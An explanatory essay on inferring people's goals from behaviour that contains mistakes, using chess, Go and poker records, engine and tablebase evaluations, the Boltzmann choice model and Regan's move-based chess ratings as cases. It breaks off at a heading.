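# Inferring Goals from Mistakes: What Chess, Go and Poker Records Show

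## Why inferring goals requires a model of mistakes

Preference inference means working out what an agent, human or machine, wants from what it does. Economists infer preferences from purchases, and machine-learning researchers try to infer them from many kinds of recorded behaviour. But people make mistakes, and a mistaken choice can look just like a choice made for a different goal. Anyone who infers a goal from behaviour therefore has to assume something about how the person goes wrong. Chess, Go and poker offer an unusual chance to check such assumptions, because the rules define winning and computers can judge the choices.

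A single chess move shows the problem. On 12 December 2024, in Singapore, the world champion Ding Liren lost the fourteenth and last game of a title match to the eighteen-year-old Gukesh Dommaraju. The match had been level until then. Ding was a pawn down, but according to the match report by FIDE (2024), the international chess federation, the game was clearly heading for a draw. On move 55 Ding offered to exchange rooks. *The new world champion* (2025), a chess column in The Spectator, explains that exchanging rooks was harmless in itself, but Ding's bishop stood in a far corner, where Gukesh could force an exchange of bishops too. That left only kings and pawns, an ending that Gukesh, playing Black, would win. Ding resigned three moves later.

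"I was totally in shock when I realized I made a blunder," Ding said afterwards. Gukesh also needed a moment to see that the move lost. But Andrei Filatov, the president of the Russian Chess Federation, told the news agency TASS that the defeat "looks like a deliberate one" (quoted in NDTV's *World Chess Body Reacts To Claims Of Ding Liren 'Deliberately Losing'*). FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, thought the accusation sounded like nonsense (Jagannathan, 2024, *Ding Lost Deliberately*).

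Hardly anyone outside Filatov's circle seems to have taken the accusation seriously, but the move is consistent with it. A player who wants to avoid defeat but overlooks the bishop in the corner would offer the rooks, and so would one who sees everything and wants to lose.

### The terms of the problem

A reward function describes an agent's goal by assigning a number to how much each outcome or step is worth to the agent. In chess, a win is usually worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) uses these values and treats each board position as a situation and each legal move as an action. A policy is the probability that an agent takes each action in each situation. At move 55, Ding's policy gave some probability to the rook exchange, some to the sturdier rook move that The Spectator recommends,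 and some to every other legal move.

An error model is an assumption about how an agent with a given goal chooses, including how it goes wrong. It maps a reward function to a policy. Preference inference works backwards, from the policy to the reward function. In tasks that unfold over many steps, such as games, researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. The error model is misspecified if it differs from the way the agent really chooses.

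Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, two machine-learning researchers who wrote a 2017 post on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning, set the inference out as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(R | moves) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Here R is a candidate reward function, and P(R) is how plausible it seemed beforehand. The error model supplies each further factor, which is the probability that an agent with that goal would choose action a in situation s.

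The conclusion depends heavily on how often champions are assumed to make such mistakes, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that one champion in ten thousand would throw a title game, and that a champion who wanted to lose would pick this move half the time. If a tired champion who wants to draw plays it 2 per cent of the time, a champion trying to lose is 25 times likelier to play it, and the chance of a deliberate loss rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 400. If a champion who wants to draw would instead make such a slip once in a million times, the odds become about 50 to 1 in favour of a deliberate loss. Only the assumed error rate has changed. Filatov's case rested on such an assumption. He said that even a first-class player would find it difficult to lose from that position. FIDE's president, Arkady Dvorkovich, replied with a different model of error, saying that "sports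 is about mistakes".

More data helps, but only up to a point. Both players played with near-perfect accuracy after the opening, which is odd for someone trying to lose. But the goal "play well for 54 moves, then lose" also fits every move of the game, and the only reason to doubt it is that it was implausible to begin with.

### Why a good forecast does not reveal the goal

More data and better prediction may not be enough to infer a person's goals. In a 2015 post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and judged it wide open in general. He thought it very tough even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

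For Ding, the table would include the Singapore position and how often he offers the rooks there. A program that copied the table would offer them just as often. Christiano observes that even a perfectly accurate model only gets as far as mimicking the human. To advise Ding, or to play better than him on his behalf, the program would have to discard his slips and keep the entries that reflect his goals. The table doesn't label which are which, so the program needs an error model to separate them. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" and not an afterthought.

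It is also hard to see how a program could learn the labels through standard training, which rewards accuracy, because accuracy does not separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. The error models in use when Christiano wrote were simple. They assumed either noise in the observations or random choice with a bias towards better actions. The Boltzmann model, which most later work on games also uses, is of the second kind. Christiano doubted that a faithful account of human imperfection would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

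Chess now has very capable move predictors. *Chessformer* (2026) presents Maia-3, a network that takes a position and both players' ratings and predicts the move that was actually played. One of its intended uses is capturing natural mistakes. A perfect version of Maia-3 would give the rook exchange the correct probability whether Filatov or Dvorkovich was right.

Steinhardt and Evans argue that training for prediction can favour the wrong goal. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A program that infers the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A program that infers the real goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors about how the work serves the goal would drop its score below 99, making the wrong theory look better. The first program fails later, when a shortcut to the goal appears and it still predicts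 boring work.

One objection is that real behaviour is richer than this. How a student studies and what she skips, for example, should reveal that she is preparing for an exam. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they point out that a model can get the underlying mechanism right and still predict less well. Their example is language modelling, where models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted text better than models built around it.

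They also list what an observer can get wrong about an agent, and each error has a counterpart in chess. The observer may think the agent can take *actions* that it can't. A beginner who has never heard of en passant, a special pawn capture, will pass up every chance to use it and may seem to dislike it. The observer may also misjudge the agent's *information*. In their example, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a program that assumes the person knew this infers that they like walking. Finally, the observer may miss a long-term *plan*. On move 29, Ding gave up a pawn to make sure that queens and rooks came off the board, but an observer who saw only that move might conclude that he wanted fewer pawns.

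In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. Finishing brings an unknown reward, and each day of delay carries a small penalty, so a perfectly rational agent would do the work on the first day or never. They gave the same nine days of choices to two inference programs. One modeled Alice as rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. When she finally did the work, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it could explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise. The other program allowed for the possibility that Alice gave extra weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never gave a high probability that she did not care.

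Better prediction might fix cases like Alice's, but not Steinhardt and Evans's last example. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well across a great many imagined circumstances, but it may still be false. People judge such cases using what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans see no easy way to turn that knowledge into a formal assumption. They conclude that predicting human actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning human values. One could reply that there may be no fact about what Bob really values. Christiano allows for something similar, that cognitive science might show the question was not well defined.

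### What chess, Go and poker supply

The rules of a game specify most of a player's goal, though not quite all of it. Checkmate wins at chess, the larger score wins at Go, and poker results are measured in chips. But Ding was probably not trying to win at move 55. FIDE's report describes his rook offer as an attempt to force a quick draw, which would have led to a tie-break at faster speeds, where his ratings were much higher than his opponent's. A draw was therefore worth more to him in that game than the standard scoring of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss implies.

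The rules also fix the list of legal actions, so nobody has to guess from a video what a player did or could have done. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so mistakes don't come from missing information about the position, although players can still fail to foresee what follows from it. In poker, mistakes can still come from missing information because each player holds cards that the others cannot see.

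Chess also provides a large quantity of evidence, which is partly why *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) recommends it as a model system. By then the free website Lichess had hosted over a billion games and was adding more than a million a day, recording every position, every move and the time spent on each move. Narayanan and colleagues drew 256 million positions from Lichess, spread evenly over players from near-beginner to elite. Go has archives too, including the games from the KGS server that *Matilda* (2026) uses for its amateur players. Poker sites also produce hand histories in bulk, but players who fold usually never show their cards, so much of the context is missing.

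Each chess game also comes with a measure of how strong the players are. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength estimated from results against other rated players. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, the system predicts that A's expected score, meaning the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, will be

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

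Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 0.76. After the game, A's rating changes by K × (actual score − E), where E is A's expected score and K sets the step size. With K at 10, beating someone 400 points stronger adds about 9 points, and beating someone 400 points weaker adds about 1. Lichess uses a descendant of this system called Glicko-2. In 2020 its average rating was 1525, and one player in ten was rated above 2000. The calculation doesn't use the moves, but treating its result as a measure of skill means assuming that both players had the goal of winning. Someone who loses on purpose also gets a low rating, and the number alone cannot distinguish that person from a weak player.

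In these games, unlike in most human activities, researchers can check people's decisions against a stronger player. A chess engine is a program that looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches, traditionally in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. The best-known engine is Stockfish. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg say that chess engines were definitively superhuman by 2005. Go engines work similarly and give a chance of winning or a margin in points.

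An engine's evaluation is an estimate, but for positions with few pieces, a tablebase gives the exact result. Its makers start from every possible checkmate and work backwards, one move at a time, until they have labelled each position a win, loss or draw under perfect play. Since 2018, tablebases have covered all positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, which is about 424 trillion positions. The work on eight pieces is unfinished. Ding's losing exchange reduced the board from nine pieces to seven, leaving a position that tablebases cover.

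Poker needs a different standard for judging mistakes, because the value of a bet depends on how the opponent interprets it. If a player bets only with strong cards, opponents soon stop calling. The standard can come from a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies. With these strategies, no player could gain much by changing only their own. They often mix actions, such as betting a certain hand 70 per cent of the time and checking otherwise. The solver also calculates the average number of chips each choice wins or loses.

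Engines and tablebases evaluate a move on the assumption that excellent play follows. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the best move by that standard can lead people into positions they will mishandle. The Spectator gave Ding perhaps a 90 per cent chance of drawing, and otherwise expected Gukesh to win. On that estimate, Ding's expected score was 0.45, while perfect play would have secured 0.5.

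Goal inference should therefore be easiest in these games. Christiano doubted that the approach would extend to designing a city or running a company, but he made an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. We would learn more from a failure in chess than from a success, because it is hard to think of a fairer test and success would prove little about tasks like designing a city.

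In the trial, a program receives the recorded moves and an error model, but not the known goal. It infers what the players wanted, and researchers compare its answer with the rules. Where the two differ, either the error model is wrong or the players wanted something that the rules leave out, as Ding did with his draw.

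## What counts as a mistake when an engine keeps the score

Before testing an error model on game records, researchers have to decide which moves were errors and how bad each one was. The usual approach is to define a mistake as a loss of value, measured by subtracting the value of the move the player chose from the value of the best move available. Even a perfect move therefore scores zero, not a gain. Lichess, in explaining how it grades accuracy, says that from an engine's standpoint "good moves don't exist", because a strong move only preserves an advantage that the position already held.

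Which value to use is less obvious. How much a given move loses can vary greatly depending on whether the loss is measured by tablebase result, evaluation in pawns or expected score.

### Tablebases, pawns and expected score

Measured by tablebase values, a move can lose only nothing, half a point or a whole point. Ding's rook offer lost half a point. Studies of blunders in simple endings use this standard because nobody can dispute it, but it is coarse. All winning moves get the same value, even if one mates in three and another wins only after thirty exact moves. Tablebases also cover few of the positions that people face. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) point out in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* that even the best engines cannot determine the best move in most positions, apart from endings with very few pieces and some forced lines.

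For everything else, researchers usually use an engine's evaluation in pawns. Strittmatter and colleagues used Stockfish 8 to grade more than 100,000 moves from professional tournaments. In one position, the engine put White 0.95 pawns ahead if Black made the best move, which was a knight move. Black captured with the queen instead, and White's advantage grew to 1.14 pawns, so the capture was 0.19 pawns worse than the best move.

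A pawn is worth more in some positions than in others. Losing 300 centipawns in a level game is a major blunder, as Lichess notes, but it makes almost no difference in a game already won or lost. Kenneth Regan (2018), in *Sliding-Scale Problems*, describes this problem in his statistical model of chess players. In his data, the average loss per move rises steadily as the position becomes more one-sided. Measuring mistakes in pawns therefore makes players who are far ahead or far behind look careless, even when the result is hardly in doubt.

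Lichess deals with this by converting centipawns into winning chances. It uses an S-shaped curve based on games among players rated 2300, and the formula simplifies to

E = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × c)),

where c is the evaluation in centipawns. Lichess calls the result a chance of winning, but a level position gets 50 per cent even though many level games end in draws, so it is better read as an expected score. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with an advantage on the board in place of an advantage in rating. Here is what it gives for a slip of exactly one pawn:

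| Evaluation before and after | Expected score before | Expected score after | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −1 | 50.0% | 40.9% | 9.1 |
| +3 to +2 | 75.1% | 67.6% | 7.5 |
| +5 to +4 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 5.0 |
| +10 to +9 | 97.5% | 96.5% | about 1 |

The same slip lowers a player's expected score, E, roughly nine times as much in a level position as when the player is ten pawns up. For small slips, the drop in E per centipawn is 0.00368 × E × (1 − E), which is largest when E is one half and shrinks towards zero as the result becomes certain.

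The expected score that a one-pawn advantage represents varies, however. On the Lichess curve it is 0.59. On a similar curve that Regan fitted to games between players rated within ten points of 2000, it is about 0.70. Stockfish now scales its evaluations so that +1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of beating an equally strong engine. According to a question on the Lichess forum, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, nearly all the other games at that evaluation are draws, which would make the expected score about 0.75. These figures differ partly because programs define a pawn differently and partly because the players differ in strength. Regan writes that an extra pawn matters little to a beginner but all but decides the game when Magnus Carlsen has it.

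Regan considers three ways to choose a curve and is satisfied with none of them. Using the engine's own rating would give a fixed standard, but not a human one. Using the player's rating makes sense when it is known, but is circular when the aim is to estimate the player's strength. A compromise rating such as 2000 is arbitrary. The choice matters for testing error models because a curve fitted to human games already reflects how often people of a certain strength spoil an advantage of a certain size. Anyone who uses it to measure mistakes has therefore assumed part of an error model.

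### The value of a position that a person has to play

Even the right curve uses only the engine's evaluation, so two positions at +1.00 get the same expected score even if one needs only routine moves and the other a series of moves that hardly anybody would find. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) tried to quantify this difference by following Stockfish's best line and estimating a player's chance of finding each move. That chance depends on the gap in evaluation between the best and second-best moves, relative to the smallest gap the player can reliably notice, which Barthelemy set at 10 centipawns for experts and 100 for beginners. If the gap were 50 centipawns at each of eight consecutive half-moves, an expert would have about a 95 per cent chance of following the whole line and a beginner about 2 per cent.

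Barthelemy applied the formula to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for non-experts. About 64 per cent of the positions were within one pawn of equality, and in that range even the experts often faced lines that were hard to follow. But nobody below elite level played in the games, so the beginners in this study are hypothetical. The formula also rates a line as hardest when the two best moves are almost equal, which is when choosing the second-best does the least harm.

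A more direct approach is to redefine value. Let Q*(s, a) be the player's expected score after move a in position s if both sides then play perfectly, which engines approximate. Let Q_H(s, a), the move's value under human continuation, be the expected score if both sides then play as people of a given rating usually do. The best move under Q* can differ from the best move under Q_H.

Suppose a club player can either sacrifice a piece or exchange queens. The sacrifice wins by force if the player finds three difficult moves in a row, but otherwise it scores only 0.1 on average. The exchange leads to an ending that is drawn with best play but is easy for the player and awkward for a typical opponent, so it scores 0.7 on average. Under perfect play, the sacrifice is worth 1 and the exchange 0.5. But if the player finds each difficult move 60 per cent of the time, the sacrifice succeeds only 22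 per cent of the time and is worth about 0.29. The sacrifice is the better practical choice only for someone who finds each move more than about 87 per cent of the time.

An observer using perfect-play values would record the queen exchange as a half-point blunder. After a few of these, the observer might infer that the player prefers quiet positions to winning. By the human values, the exchange was the best move and the player was trying to win.

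What counts as a mistake also depends on the opponent's fallibility. Regan worries that measures of accuracy penalise enterprising players, who set problems that a computer can solve but a human opponent usually won't. He proposes measuring the challenge a position poses as the sum of p × δ over the opponent's possible moves, where p is the probability of a move and δ is how much it loses. If 30 per cent of opponents fall into a trap that loses them 0.4, the trap gains 0.12 on average, so setting it is a good idea even if it gives up 0.03 against perfect play.

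If we assume that people will play out the rest of the game, a position's value is an average over all the moves the player might make, including the bad ones, so a better-than-average move raises it. Narayanan and colleagues used this idea to decide when a computer should step in and replace a player's move. They further trained an existing network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, on their Lichess positions so that it predicted the next move and the final result for players of any given rating. They used the predicted result as the human value and Stockfish's evaluation as the value under near-perfect play.

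They first compared the two in simulation, using 100,000 positions at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. In each position they tried the move the human had played, Stockfish's choice, and the move with the highest human value, then had the network play out the game 64 times. The move with the highest human value did best at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish's choice was more than two percentage points at 800, but only about 0.3 points at 2400, where players are better able to follow up an engine's move. The margins are small, and the test favoured the method because the same network chose the moves and played out the games.

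In another simulation, the computer could step in repeatedly. Human values remained the better guide for 800-rated players even when the computer made up to half of the moves, but for 2400-rated players, Stockfish's choices became the better guide once the computer made more than about one move in twenty. This makes sense because the continuation becomes less human as the computer makes more of the moves.

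Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 players from local chess clubs to play a total of 600 games. The researchers chose positions in which they expected the human-value move to score at least 20 percentage points better than both Stockfish's move and the network's imitation of a human. Each participant took over just after one of the three kinds of move and finished the game at blitz speed against the network. Among players rated below 2000, the human-value move did significantly better than either alternative, by more than 35 points at the lowest level. Among the strongest players it did no better than Stockfish's move, although the simulation had predicted the same large advantage for them.

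The experiment shows that an engine's best move can be a much worse practical choice for ordinary players. It doesn't show that this happens often, because the researchers went looking for such positions. The failure among the strongest players also suggests that the network underestimated how well they handle Stockfish's moves. The participants hadn't chosen the move that led to their position, which may have been a particular handicap when only an engine would think of that move.

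Human values therefore seem to be the fairer standard for judging whether somebody chose well, but they make goal inference harder because calculating them requires a model of how people go wrong later in the game. It is also unclear how well players can foresee their own mistakes. The club player above might sacrifice the piece out of overconfidence, which would be a mistake about their own ability as much as about chess.

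### Points and winning chances in Go

Go has a further ambiguity. Under the usual rules, the size of the winning margin does not matter, so a move can lose points but make victory more likely.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, reports both a player's chance of winning, called the *winrate*, and the player's lead in points, called the *scoreLead*. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how it learned, by playing against itself, to predict the final margin as well as the winner. KataGo's documentation defines the scoreLead as the number of points a player could give up before the game became even. A third number, *scoreSelfplay*, is the average margin if KataGo plays both sides to the end. In the documentation's sample analysis, the leader has a winrate of 87 per cent, a scoreLead of 8.2 points and a scoreSelfplay of 10.4.

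The last two numbers differ because KataGo does not try only to maximise points. A user called emerus raised the distinction on a Go forum in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, objecting to treating the average self-play margin as the lead. Wu offered to have KataGo instead predict how many points would make the game even. Another discussion, *Score mean versus probability*, shows how averages can mislead in Go with the example of a player who will win by 50 points if an attack on a large group succeeds and lose by 2 if it fails. If the attack works one time in ten, the player is 3.2 points ahead on average but will probably lose.

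The reverse happens when a leader plays safe. Suppose Black is about ten points ahead and has two options. A quiet defensive move wins by 5 points 99% of the time and otherwise loses by 5. A greedier move wins by 14 points 90% of the time, but otherwise a group dies and Black loses by 30. The greedy move has an average margin of 9.6 points against 4.9 for the quiet one, so the quiet move is a mistake of almost 5 points when moves are scored by margin. The greedy move is the mistake when they are scored by chance of winning, which it lowers by 9 percentage points. Wu observes that strong players in many strategy games play simply when they are winning and look for complications when they are losing. Someone who measured only points might take this for a change of goal mid-game.

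KataGo's own goal is a mixture of the two. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and Wu added a smaller reward for points:

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b).

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin KataGo currently predicts, b is the width of the board and c sets how much points matter. The arctangent flattens out, so there is little to gain from chasing an enormous win. With c at 0.4, the value Wu used for most of the training, finishing ten points better than predicted on a full-sized board adds about 0.12, as much as six percentage points of winning chance. In the example above, the quiet move still scores higher, at about 0.91 to 0.82. Wu included points partly to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games, since a program that maximises only its chance of winning has no reason to play sensibly once the result is settled. But this means that KataGo's preferred move may not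 be the one most likely to win.

KataGo can also drop the assumption that both players are equally strong. One setting evaluates the position as though one side could search up to eight times as much as the other, and a related network imitates human players from near-beginners to professionals. But the best-known study of human Go decisions used the ordinary winning chances, which assume equal strength.

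### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and strong programs became widely available over the following year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, asked whether professionals then began to play better. They analysed 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the Go program KataGo chose the move it preferred and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two. The quality score was 100 minus the difference between those chances in percentage points, so a move as good as KataGo's scored 100.

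By this measure, the quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the move in each game that first departed from every earlier game in their records. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves were about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1, almost closing the gap.

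Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved only by memorising the computer's moves. They removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. So did moves later in the opening, where the position was almost always new, and replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. *Computers and chess masters*, an article on how AI has changed elite play, describes further evidence from players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

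That makes a good case that AI changed how professionals play. It is harder to say whether they improved by the same amount, because KataGo estimates the score as if players of its own strength took over both sides. A sharp opening move from 1970 may have been excellent against a human opponent of the time and still lose two points on this scale. Modern professionals also study with programs like KataGo, so some of the rise could come from adopting its style in positions where humans would do equally well playing another way. The memorisation tests don't rule this out, since a player can absorb a style without copying moves. Safe play matters less here, because few professional games are decided within 60 moves.

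The flat line before 2016 and the rise after it illustrate a problem for preference inference. Professionals presumably wanted to win as much in 1970 as in 2020. An error model fitted to one period would be inaccurate for the other, and an observer who missed the change in skill would have to attribute the different moves to a change in what players wanted.

### When the engine is wrong

Engine evaluations also depend on how long the program searches and which version it is. According to Stockfish's documentation, a search to "depth 30" doesn't examine every possibility for thirty half-moves, because the program discards more than 90 per cent of moves. Discarding them lets it look much further ahead in promising lines, but sometimes makes it miss a short checkmate that a simpler program would have found.

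Changes between engine versions can make a record show mistakes the player didn't make. Since version 16, Stockfish has reported about 200 pawns when it finds a forced path to a position that tablebases list as won. If a player goes from +200 to +8, subtraction gives a blunder of 192 pawns, while the Lichess curve gives a loss of about five percentage points in winning chances. Regan found the differences between programs so troublesome that he resigned himself to refitting his model for each major release, which takes about 250,000 processor-hours per set of training data. He points out that developers can rescale a program's evaluations however they like, because its play stays the same as long as the moves are ranked in the same order.

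Positions with known answers show how far an engine can be from the truth. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tests KataGo on Go endgame puzzles that a specialised program can solve exactly. In each of 22 difficult puzzles, White can win by half a point. With a strong network and a short search, KataGo chose a winning move about 74 per cent of the time. Longer searches improved the results at first, then made them worse. In one puzzle, KataGo never rated White's chances above 40 per cent after any move, even though one of them wins. The paper also reports that earlier work comparing Leela Chess Zero with chess tablebases found cases where the network suggested the right move but a short search switched to a wrong one.

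These puzzles are much harder than ordinary endgames, and in easier ones KataGo almost always found a winning move. Such engine errors hardly matter when judging an amateur who leaves a queen where the opponent can take it. They matter more when studying top players, whose mistakes may be as small as a fifth of a pawn or half a percentage point. They could also distort an inferred goal if they consistently favor one kind of move. Husna and Müller found that KataGo often chose a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move elsewhere, so a person who correctly declined such captures would appear to dislike taking stones.

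Strittmatter and colleagues tried to get a fairer benchmark by comparing professionals with an engine of similar strength. They limited Stockfish 8 to a search depth of 12, which they estimated to be worth a rating of about 2700, and gave it the same positions that the humans had faced. They then graded both sets of moves with a Stockfish 8 search to depth 21. In 60 per cent of cases the human and the limited engine did equally well. The comparison partly accounts for the difficulty of each position, but the benchmark and the grading are not fully independent, because both use the same evaluation function. If that function misjudges a type of position, the limited engine is likely to make the move that the deeper search wrongly rates best, and a better move by a human who sees further is graded as a mistake.

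## The Boltzmann model and how well it fits chess moves

Once an engine has put a value on every legal move, an error model has to turn those values into probabilities. The Boltzmann model does this with one extra number. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, the probability of choosing a is

P(a | s) = e^(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(β × Q(s, b)),

where the sum covers every available action b. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the player chooses better actions. At β = 0 all legal moves are equally likely, and as β grows the player comes closer to always finding the best one. The physicists Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Gibbs worked with this formula in the 1870s, and economists know it as multinomial logit. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), it is the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning.

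Suppose a player has three moves, worth 0.55, 0.50 and 0.20 in expected score, and β is 10. The exponentials of β times each value are about 244.7, 148.4 and 7.4, which add up to 400.5. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 61, 37 and 2 per cent. A more reliable player, with β at 50, would choose the best move 92 per cent of the time and almost never the third.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the moves' values, not on how hard those differences are to see. If all three moves were worth 0.3 more, the probabilities would be the same. Each additional 0.05 lost makes a move about 1.65 times less likely, so a move that loses 0.35 is about 33 times less likely than the best move.

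The formula also contains only the product of β and the values, so we cannot separate the two using a player's moves alone. Values of 5.5, 5 and 2 with β at 1 give exactly the same probabilities as before. A player who cares ten times as much about the result but chooses a tenth as reliably would leave the same record, however many games we collected. If the model is right, we can still infer relative values from the record. An observer who saw the three moves played 61, 37 and 2 per cent of the time could take logarithms and work out that the third move fell short of the best by about seven times as much as the second did. This makes the model convenient for preference inference. In chess, the rules fix the scale by making a win worth 1 and a loss 0, so we can measure β.

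### Two arguments for the formula

One argument starts from an axiom that Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, proposed in 1959. As *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) describes it, each option has a positive strength, and the probability that a person chooses it equals its share of the total strength of the available options. The ratio of two options' probabilities therefore doesn't depend on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

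Deriving an exponential formula from the strengths requires one more assumption, that the ratio of two moves' strengths depends only on the difference in their values. Suppose a second move is 0.05 worse than the first, and a third is 0.05 worse than the second. The two neighboring pairs then have the same ratio, and the ratio between the first and third moves is that ratio squared. Doubling the difference therefore squares the ratio, and the only smooth function that behaves this way is the exponential. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* gives a fuller proof that covers tasks with many steps, and offers it as a justification for softmax (the machine-learning name for the formula) as a design choice. People's actual choices may not satisfy the axioms.

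There is a well-known reason to think they don't. Suppose the player in the example could carry out the second plan with either rook, so that two moves are worth 0.50. The Boltzmann model then gives the best move 45 per cent instead of 61, and the two rook moves 27 per cent each. But a player who first decides on a plan and only then picks a rook would still choose the best move 61 per cent of the time. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* uses duplicates like this to tell Luce's axiom apart from a rival theory, elimination by aspects. In that theory, people discard options that lack some feature, so they keep or discard duplicates together. The study tested Jev, an AI model that returns a probability for each option in a list, and every added option shifted the odds between two others. The same test should work on chess positions with near-duplicate moves.

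The other argument is about what an observer should assume if they know only that a player's average result falls short of the best by some amount ε. Many sets of move probabilities would fit this fact. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out set that fits, because anything more concentrated would build in a further assumption about the player. Entropy here is −Σ p ln p, and maximising it for a given average value produces the Boltzmann formula. The smaller ε is, the larger β has to be. In the three-move example, the player with β at 10 loses 0.025 on average, and an observer who knew only that figure would calculate the same probabilities of 61, 37 and 2 per cent.

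The most spread-out guess is a sensible default for somebody who knows only an average, but with thousands of games we can check whether it is right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also points out that the Boltzmann model isn't the only plausible account of noisy choice. A player might misjudge each move by a random amount and then play whatever looks best. This leads to the Boltzmann formula only if the misjudgments follow one particular distribution.

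### Rating players by their moves

Regan is a computer scientist and international master who tests cheating allegations for FIDE. His model began as a way to measure skill from moves instead of game results. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) collected games between players with nearly equal Elo ratings, with a separate set for each hundred points from 1600 to 2700. They used the chess engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 moves in each position. They left out the first eight turns of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

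They described each player with two numbers. The *sensitivity*, s, is the scale on which the player notices differences in value, and a lower s means a sharper eye for small ones. The *consistency*, c, governs how well the player avoids large mistakes, and higher is better. In Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, the world champion Anatoly Karpov illustrates good sensitivity, and another champion, Mikhail Tal, illustrates good consistency because of his ability to survive tactical minefields. If δ is how much a move loses compared with the best one, its share is

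y = e^(−(δ/s)^c).

If c were 1 and probabilities were proportional to these shares, this would be the Boltzmann model with β = 1/s. Regan and Haworth instead let c vary and turned shares into probabilities by a different rule, explained below with the London test. They also scaled δ so that a lost pawn counts as 0.69 in a level position, but only 0.29 when the player drops from three pawns ahead to two.

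| Elo rating (2006–2009) | s | c | Best move played, predicted / actual | Average scaled loss, predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% / 56.3% | 0.056 / 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% / 51.8% | 0.072 / 0.074 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% / 46.1% | 0.110 / 0.115 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% / 42.9% | 0.133 / 0.137 |

Sensitivity improved fairly smoothly with rating, although players rated 1800 had slightly better values than those rated 1900. The values were also stable over time. Players rated 2500 had an s of 0.091 in the late 1970s and 0.093 thirty years later, so Regan and Haworth concluded that ratings had hardly inflated.

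So two numbers computed from moves alone capture much of what Elo ratings measure from results. The small gaps in the table are weaker evidence of a good fit because Regan and Haworth fitted the parameters to the same games. The engine was also poorly suited to evaluating the best players' moves. At the search depth used, Regan and Haworth estimated its rating as 2650 to 2700, no higher than the top group's. Like Elo ratings, the method assumes the players' goal.

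The usual way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the recorded moves as probable as possible. This matters for preference inference because the Bayesian calculation described earlier uses the same measure to compare candidate goals. Regan and Haworth tried maximum likelihood, but the fitted model came nowhere near the right rate of best moves or the right average loss, so they used another method. If a model is correct and the data plentiful, all reasonable fitting methods should give about the same parameters, so a disagreement this large means the model is misspecified.

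### The London 1883 test

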